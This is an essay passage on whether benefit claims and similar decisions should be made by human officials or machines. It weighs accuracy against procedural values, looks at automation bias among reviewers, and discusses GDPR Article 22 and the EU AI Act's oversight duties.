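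One explanation Chen and Xie suggest is that a program turns a single tragic choice into a policy. If participants were thinking about every future train the robot might divert, the outcomes weren't equal. Another is that people object to giving a machine such a task. In their written explanations, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot objected to a machine making life-or-death decisions, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without the reminder. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort these responses and treat the figures as tentative.

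### When handing over the decision changes the result

People may behave differently when they hand a task to a machine, so replacing a person with a machine may not keep everything else the same, as a matched pair requires. Suppose someone rolls a die in private and earns more money for reporting a higher number. To cheat, they have to report a number they know is false. If a machine makes the report instead, the person might only set its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

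Giving a machine a goal may make it easier for people to cheat, because they don't have to tell it explicitly to lie. Some people who would never report a false number themselves might be willing to set profit as the goal and leave the rest to the machine.

A benefits manager who would never tell an official to refuse valid claims might be willing to set a machine's goal to "reduce spending". Someone who thinks only outcomes matter would then have a good reason to keep the official, who would need an explicit order and might disobey it. That reason would concern only the results, so it wouldn't show that a decision is better in itself when a person makes it.

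### From attitudes to values

Suppose three people say in a survey that a machine should not decide the woman's disability claim. The first believes that a fellow citizen owes her a decision. The second has spent hours using automated telephone menus and has concluded that machines mishandle unusual cases. The third has never dealt with such a machine and finds the idea creepy. All three give the same answer, but only the first is expressing a view about the final value of a human decision. The second is applying a rule of thumb about accuracy, and the third's discomfort may simply fade with familiarity.

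A long and convincing record of correct decisions should satisfy someone who objects to a machine because they doubt its accuracy, and a year of using it might satisfy someone who is just not used to it. Neither should change the mind of someone who values a human decision for its own sake. In Bigman and Gray's study, most people chose the computer once it had a clear advantage in success rate, but someone who values a human decision can also think that 20 extra failures in 100 are too many. Better evidence comes from people who believe that the machine is just as accurate and still object. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results suggest that there are some, but the objection was small on average, and the lack of an override may explain it.

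Even a preference that survives such tests doesn't prove that human decisions have final value. A whole society can share a prejudice, as in Williams's example of people made miserable by the sight of a minority. But philosophers can't ignore popular judgments altogether, since they rely on their own judgments about cases involving bath tubs, runaway boulders and weapons laboratories. It seems reasonable to give a judgment more weight when people hold it with accurate information and have nothing to gain from it. People can gain from having a manager they can charm, so by this standard their preference for one deserves less weight. The judgment that a hearing makes a procedure fairer deserves somewhat more, because participants were rating a stranger's case and made that judgment regardless of who conducted the hearing.

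Attitudes that fade with experience are also hard to interpret. If people stop objecting to machine decisions after ten years, they may have learned that their fears were unfounded, or they may have become used to losing something. People who grew up without hearings might not miss them, but this would be poor evidence that nobody owed them one. In some cases the value itself could change with the attitude, as Scanlon's symbolic value does when customs change.

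Public attitudes matter to an instrumentalist even when they rest on a mistake. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. If claimants distrust a machine that works well and stop applying for money they need, the office has a reason to keep its officials, at least until it can persuade them to trust the machine. This reason depends on the effects of the distrust and is not evidence that the distrust is justified.

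A better experiment would measure what participants believe instead of telling them what to believe. Researchers could show them how an official and a machine had decided the same 50 old claims, then have them bet money on how many of the next 50 each would get right. They could also vary separately whether the claimant gets a hearing and whether anyone can overturn the decision. Some participants would bet on equal scores and still say that a human should decide the claim. Their objection could hardly be about accuracy, so the researchers could ask them for their reasons.

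## Weighing process against outcome when a machine could decide

Even if the woman who can walk two hundred metres lost something when a machine refused her claim without a hearing, whether the office should keep its officials still depends on how much worse they are than the machine at deciding claims.

### What a human decision costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office decides 10,000 claims a year. Its officials get 8% of them wrong and a machine would get 5% wrong, so keeping the officials means 800 mistakes a year instead of 500. Let h be the final value of having a person decide one claim, and c the harm that one mistake does. If nothing else differs, the office should keep its officials only if

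10,000h > 300c

which is the same as h > 0.03c. A human decision must be worth more than 3% of the harm of a mistake. If a mistake does £3,000 worth of harm, that comes to £90 a claim, and all £90 has to be final value, on top of any comfort that claimants take from dealing with a person.

When people make more mistakes than a machine, the value a human decision must have to justify choosing it rises with the stakes, because each mistake does more harm. Suppose human judges wrongly sent defendants to prison for forty years three percentage points more often than a machine did. A human decision would then have to be worth about as much to each defendant as avoiding fourteen months in prison, which is 3% of forty years. Susienka argued that people should make the gravest decisions, but high stakes favour a human decision-maker only if the value of a human decision grows faster than the harm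 of a mistake.

Some mistakes may also be worse than others, which a simple count doesn't show. Perhaps the officials' 800 mistakes are 300 wrongful refusals and 500 wrongful payments, while the machine's 500 are 400 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful payments. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than four times as bad as a wrongful payment should then prefer the officials, even without giving the process any value.

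Surveys give only a rough idea of how large h might be. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer once it succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the doctor, so if they believed the figures, they valued a human decision at less than 0.2c. The result doesn't show whether they would keep the officials if the gap were three points.

### Who bears the extra mistakes

The inequality compares the sum of small benefits to 10,000 people with serious harm to 300. Scanlon argued against adding up benefits in this way in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones, a television station worker, is trapped under equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable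 to what Jones is suffering. A man who can't walk and has wrongly lost his income could likewise say that no number of slightly more respectful decisions makes up for his loss.

Nobody knows in advance who the extra 300 will be, though. Before the decision, each claimant faces either a machine or an official who is three percentage points more likely to get the claim wrong. People often accept small risks of serious harm for modest benefits, as when they drive across town to see a friend. If every claimant would accept this risk for the sake of a human decision, it is hard to see who could object beforehand. But some claimants would refuse. A mistake would do more harm to someone with no savings, and people who find officials frightening would benefit less from meeting one.

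### Letting claimants ask for an official

The office could let the machine decide and provide an official for anyone who asks. Suppose 2,000 claimants ask, and an official decides each of their claims afresh. If their cases are typical, the number of mistakes is

8,000 × 5% + 2,000 × 8% = 400 + 160 = 560

compared with 500 if the machine decides everything. The extra 60 mistakes work out at 0.03 for each human decision, exactly as before. But the human decisions now go to people who want them, and those people mostly run the extra risk themselves. (The public runs some of it, since an official may wrongly pay a claim.)

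People whom the machine has wrongly refused have more reason to ask for an official, so those who ask probably aren't typical. If the 2,000 cases include 300 of the machine's 500 mistakes, 200 remain in the other 8,000 cases and the officials add 160, for a total of 360. Fresh decisions reduce the number of mistakes whenever the machine gets more than 8% of the reviewed cases wrong.

Hearings could help even in typical cases if the official starts from the machine's decision and the claimant provides information the machine lacked. The machine gets 100 of 2,000 typical cases wrong. If hearings lead officials to correct 60 of those mistakes but wrongly overturn 1% of the 1,900 correct decisions, or 19, the total number of mistakes falls from 100 to 59.

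| What happens in the 2,000 cases | Mistakes in those cases | Mistakes in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's decision stands | 100 | 500 |
| Officials decide typical cases afresh | 160 | 560 |
| Officials decide afresh, and 300 of the machine's mistakes are among the cases | 160 | 360 |
| Hearings correct 60 mistakes in typical cases and add 19 | 59 | 459 |
| Officials approve whatever the machine decided | 100 | 500 |

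In typical cases, officials who approve every decision the machine makes will make fewer mistakes than officials who decide each case afresh. An office that judged its reviewers only by their mistakes might therefore prefer the ones who never opened the file. If a claimant had asked for a person to consider her case, one of these reviewers would sign the decision without considering it.

### Whether a hearing can have a price

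These sums treat a hearing as something an office may give up if it gains enough in return. On another view, some procedural claims are rights, and an office can't override one person's right just because other people would gain more. Suppose cancelling the woman's hearing would free enough time to prevent one mistake in somebody else's case, or five. Someone who weighs values must find the cancellation easier to justify if it prevents five, while someone who thinks she has a right to the hearing can say that the number makes no difference. Criminal courts come close to this second view, since a judge may not skip the defence's case even if the hour saved would prevent two errors in other trials.

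But a right to a hearing doesn't settle the dispute in the officials' favour. Dworkin held that a person whom the law favours has a right to win, so the people who suffer from the officials' extra wrongful refusals have rights too. A defender of hearings can reply that an office can give everyone a hearing, while no procedure can guarantee that it will never make a mistake, so claimants can demand at most a hearing and reasonable accuracy. Officials who are wrong 8% of the time might provide both, but 8% would begin to look unreasonable if a machine were wrong only 0.1% of the time.

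Many defenders of rights accept that a right gives way when enough is at stake, a position called threshold deontology. They might hold that claimants have a right to a human decision unless officials are more than ten percentage points worse than the machine. The office would then keep its officials if the gap were three points and replace them if it were fifteen. Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Threshold deontologists would find it hard to explain why the limit should be ten points and not nine, but people who weigh values have the same trouble with h.

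The two views also differ about what an office owes people once a machine has taken over. If a hearing is only one value among others, an office that drops hearings for a large enough gain owes nobody anything. If a hearing is a right, the office should first look for a way to get the gain and keep the hearings, and it may owe something to the people who go without. A right also belongs to a particular person, who can waive it, so a claimant who would rather deal with a machine can give up her hearing. If the value belonged to the decision itself, it would be lost even if she didn't mind.

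Only some reasons for caring about process look like rights a claimant could hold. She can demand a hearing, an explanation and a chance to challenge the refusal. She can hardly demand that an official earn credit or moral worth by refusing her, so the office may weigh those against its mistakes without wronging her. Legitimacy can't be weighed against mistakes at all. The retired doctor who intercepted her claim would gain no right to decide it by making fewer mistakes than the office.

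### Ways to combine officials and machines

An office that wants both accuracy and a fair process can divide the work in several ways, and each keeps different values.

The most cautious option is to use the machine as an adviser. An official hears the claimant, reads the file and forms a view, and only then looks at the machine's recommendation. This keeps almost everything valuable about a human decision, since the official can still respond to the claimant's reasons, deserve credit for judging well and answer for the result. But it takes at least as long as deciding without the machine, and it reduces mistakes only if officials can tell when to change their minds.

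Having the machine draft each decision for an official to sign or change is quicker. Formally, the official still has the final say, and the office has somebody who can answer for a refusal. But a conscientious official could study every draft without ever speaking to a claimant. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the person subject to a decision must have room to understand, question and reshape it, however well the official judges. By that standard, requiring a human signature protects responsibility, and perhaps moral worth, better than it protects the claim to a hearing.

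With human review on request, by contrast, no person considers most claims, but anyone who objects can speak to someone able to overturn the refusal. Claimants also get a choice about who decides, which has some value even for those who never use it because, as Scanlon thinks, having a choice can matter apart from making one. The weakness, as Ben Green points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), is that the people affected bear the burden of requesting a review. Someone who is ill, reads badly or assumes that the computer must be right is unlikely to ask. An office could lighten the burden by explaining each refusal clearly and telephoning every refused claimant to offer a review.

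With sampled review, officials check some of the machine's decisions whether or not anyone complains. If they check 500 of the 10,000 at random and the machine is still wrong 5% of the time, they should find about 25 mistakes. If they find 40, the machine has probably got worse. Sampled review helps the office answer for the system and lets parliament see what the machine has in effect decided, so it supports responsibility and legitimacy. It does little for individuals, since it leaves about 475 mistakes uncorrected and gives nobody a hearing.

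Officials might find more mistakes by checking the decisions the machine is least confident about, provided that its confidence is a good guide. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which includes an experiment on how to route a model's outputs, concludes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not just on the reviewers' competence. The experiment covered one task and one model, and didn't observe what reviewers did. The paper's general point still applies to the benefit office. If the machine were wrong about people with fluctuating illnesses but highly confident in those decisions, their files would never reach an official.

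Finally, people could set the rules and leave every individual decision to the machine. They would choose the fifty-metre limit, decide what evidence counts, and set the confidence level required for the machine to refuse a claim. Huq's well-calibrated machine decision would fit this arrangement. The arrangement keeps the choice of goals and values in human hands, as Moor wanted, and it preserves legitimacy if the people who set the rules have the authority to do so. Claimants would be treated consistently, but they would have no hearing before a person, and no official would have thought about their case.

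Those who set the rules can also come into conflict with those who apply them. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes an employment service that uses an algorithm to recommend which job seekers should get help such as training. Politicians or regulators choose the algorithm to serve public goals, such as lower unemployment among women, but a caseworker makes the final decision about each person. If caseworkers can overrule the algorithm as they like, those who chose it no longer control which goals the service pursues. A well-meaning caseworker might give every training place to the people most likely to find a job, even though the policy was meant to help those least likely to.

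Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that this can go wrong when caseworkers may change only a small share of the recommendations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that machine A would make 500 mistakes by itself and machine B would make 520, and that caseworkers may change at most 100 decisions. A gives only a score, and the caseworkers' changes add 60 mistakes. B explains its recommendations, and their changes remove 40. A minister who compared only the mistakes each machine would make by itself would buy A and get 560 mistakes, when B would have led to 480. As one remedy, Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest comparing how badly each algorithm could turn out if caseworkers made the worst changes they were allowed to make.

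Giving a human the final decision can therefore reduce legitimacy. If parliament has set the policy and officials quietly replace it with their own, claimants are subject to a choice the officials had no right to make. The office could avoid this by letting officials correct factual errors and weigh circumstances that the rules leave open, but not change the policy's aims.

The arrangements can also be combined, so that parliament sets the rules, a machine applies them, officials check a random sample of its decisions, and a person hears anyone who objects. The woman could then get a hearing, reasons, and someone who could answer for the rule. She would lack only an official who had considered her claim before she complained.

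### Whether reviewers really decide

Most of these arrangements depend on what people do when they see a machine's recommendation. Psychologists call overreliance on automated advice "automation bias." Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the policies rely on abilities most people don't seem to have. Reviewers often defer to the machine, and when they overrule it, they often do so badly. Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security, and proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

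From 2014, for example, Poland's job centres used a computer to score unemployed people's answers to a set of questions and assign each person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. One question asked about the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 ready-made answers. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, 65% of people were in the second profile and 33% in the third, and the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that unemployed people had no right to learn how the system judged them, challenge the result or demand that a person intervene. Staff could change a profile, but a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in less than 1% of cases.

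Officials who rarely change the machine's decisions may still be reviewing them carefully, since a nearly perfect system would need few corrections. But making few changes limits how many mistakes they can correct. In the invented office, where the machine gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, officials who changed only 1% of its decisions could correct at most 100 of those mistakes, leaving at least 400 in place.

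Reviewers may also be worst at noticing the mistakes that matter most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people who monitored a machine's recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. Expertise doesn't always protect reviewers from a machine's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

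A caseworker may trust a program more if it seems only to apply the law. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool listed in a public register of algorithms. The register emphasises that a caseworker always has the final say, which the study calls "a comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers could treat the tool's output as a neutral statement of the rules, and their managers could encourage them to. The study identifies ways oversight might fail, but it didn't count how often caseworkers disagreed with Avola.

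By contrast, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, finds no clear evidence that they rely too much on algorithms. In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges who saw a computer's assessment of a defendant's risk of reoffending followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their decisions were not significantly more or less accurate than those of judges who didn't see it. The 70% overstates the computer's influence, because judges would often have reached the same decision without it. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice.

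Such advice may also lose influence over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a study in Kentucky, where judges adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. This drift reduces the risk that judges will simply approve whatever the tool recommends, but also the chance that it will make them more accurate.

Judges who overrule a machine can catch something it misses, but they can also make its decisions worse. In research that *Man and machine* reviews, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice partly according to the offender's age, marital status, employment and race, and that the departures for race meant longer sentences for Black offenders. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants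 who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating features. The less accurate judges more often jailed people who had an address in another state, although this did little to predict whether they would misbehave before trial.

Working conditions may partly explain the difference between judges and job centre staff. A judge has high status and expects to disagree with people. A caseworker may have to justify to a manager every change they make to the system's output, but not their approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists what a reviewer needs, including the knowledge that they may overrule the system, training on cases where it is wrong, and an assurance that their career won't suffer if making changes slows them down.

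An office could also test its reviewers by slipping twenty drafts with known mistakes into their files each month. If the reviewers caught sixteen, claimants would have good reason to think that a person had considered their case. If they caught two, the official's signature would preserve little except a person to blame, because nobody would have weighed the claimant's reasons and the official could earn no credit for a judgment they never made. The office could then use the signature for agency laundering by telling the public that a trained official had approved every refusal.

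### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents.

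In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits, in principle, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. A national law can authorise a machine to decide benefit claims, but it must include safeguards, which the court said include at least the right to have a person intervene, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. The law thus lets a legislature dispense with a human decision-maker but protects a claimant's access to a person who will listen.

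The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each had counted, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only provided information and that its business partners made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

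The CJEU ruled that when a lender draws strongly on such a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, OQ might have had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, because officially it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have explained it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

The ruling concerned a company that sold scores to other companies, and the court didn't consider an official who signs drafts from the office's own machine. But its worry about people getting round Article 22 seems to apply to that case too. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An office whose officials approved every draft would have trouble showing that its decisions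 weren't solely automated.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples. A system that assesses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit is high-risk even if it only makes a recommendation to a case handler. A tool that summarises medical reports can be exempt if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This review matters because a summary can omit relevant facts. If one recorded that a woman could walk two hundred metres but not that she could do so only on good days, a case handler who read nothing else would decide her case believing she could always walk that far.

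Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

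These duties might not be enough to prevent rubber-stamping. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. A supplier can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but can't reduce the number of files a manager expects a caseworker to finish in a day.

Article 14 also gives a mainly instrumental reason for human oversight, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter could accept that aim. Article 22 of the GDPR is partly instrumental too, since the CJEU explains it by the particular risks of automated processing. But risk alone is less able to explain a right to express one's point of view, because every claimant has that right, including those with nothing to say that would change the result.

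The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready, and in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, including those that assess benefit claims, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefit office that installed its system in 2026 and never significantly changed it could therefore run it for almost four years before the Act required anyone to oversee it.

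Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, though its wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising it as part of a separate package of changes to data law. The law firm Freshfields reported in 2026 that negotiations were continuing and that it expected an agreement in the first half of 2027.
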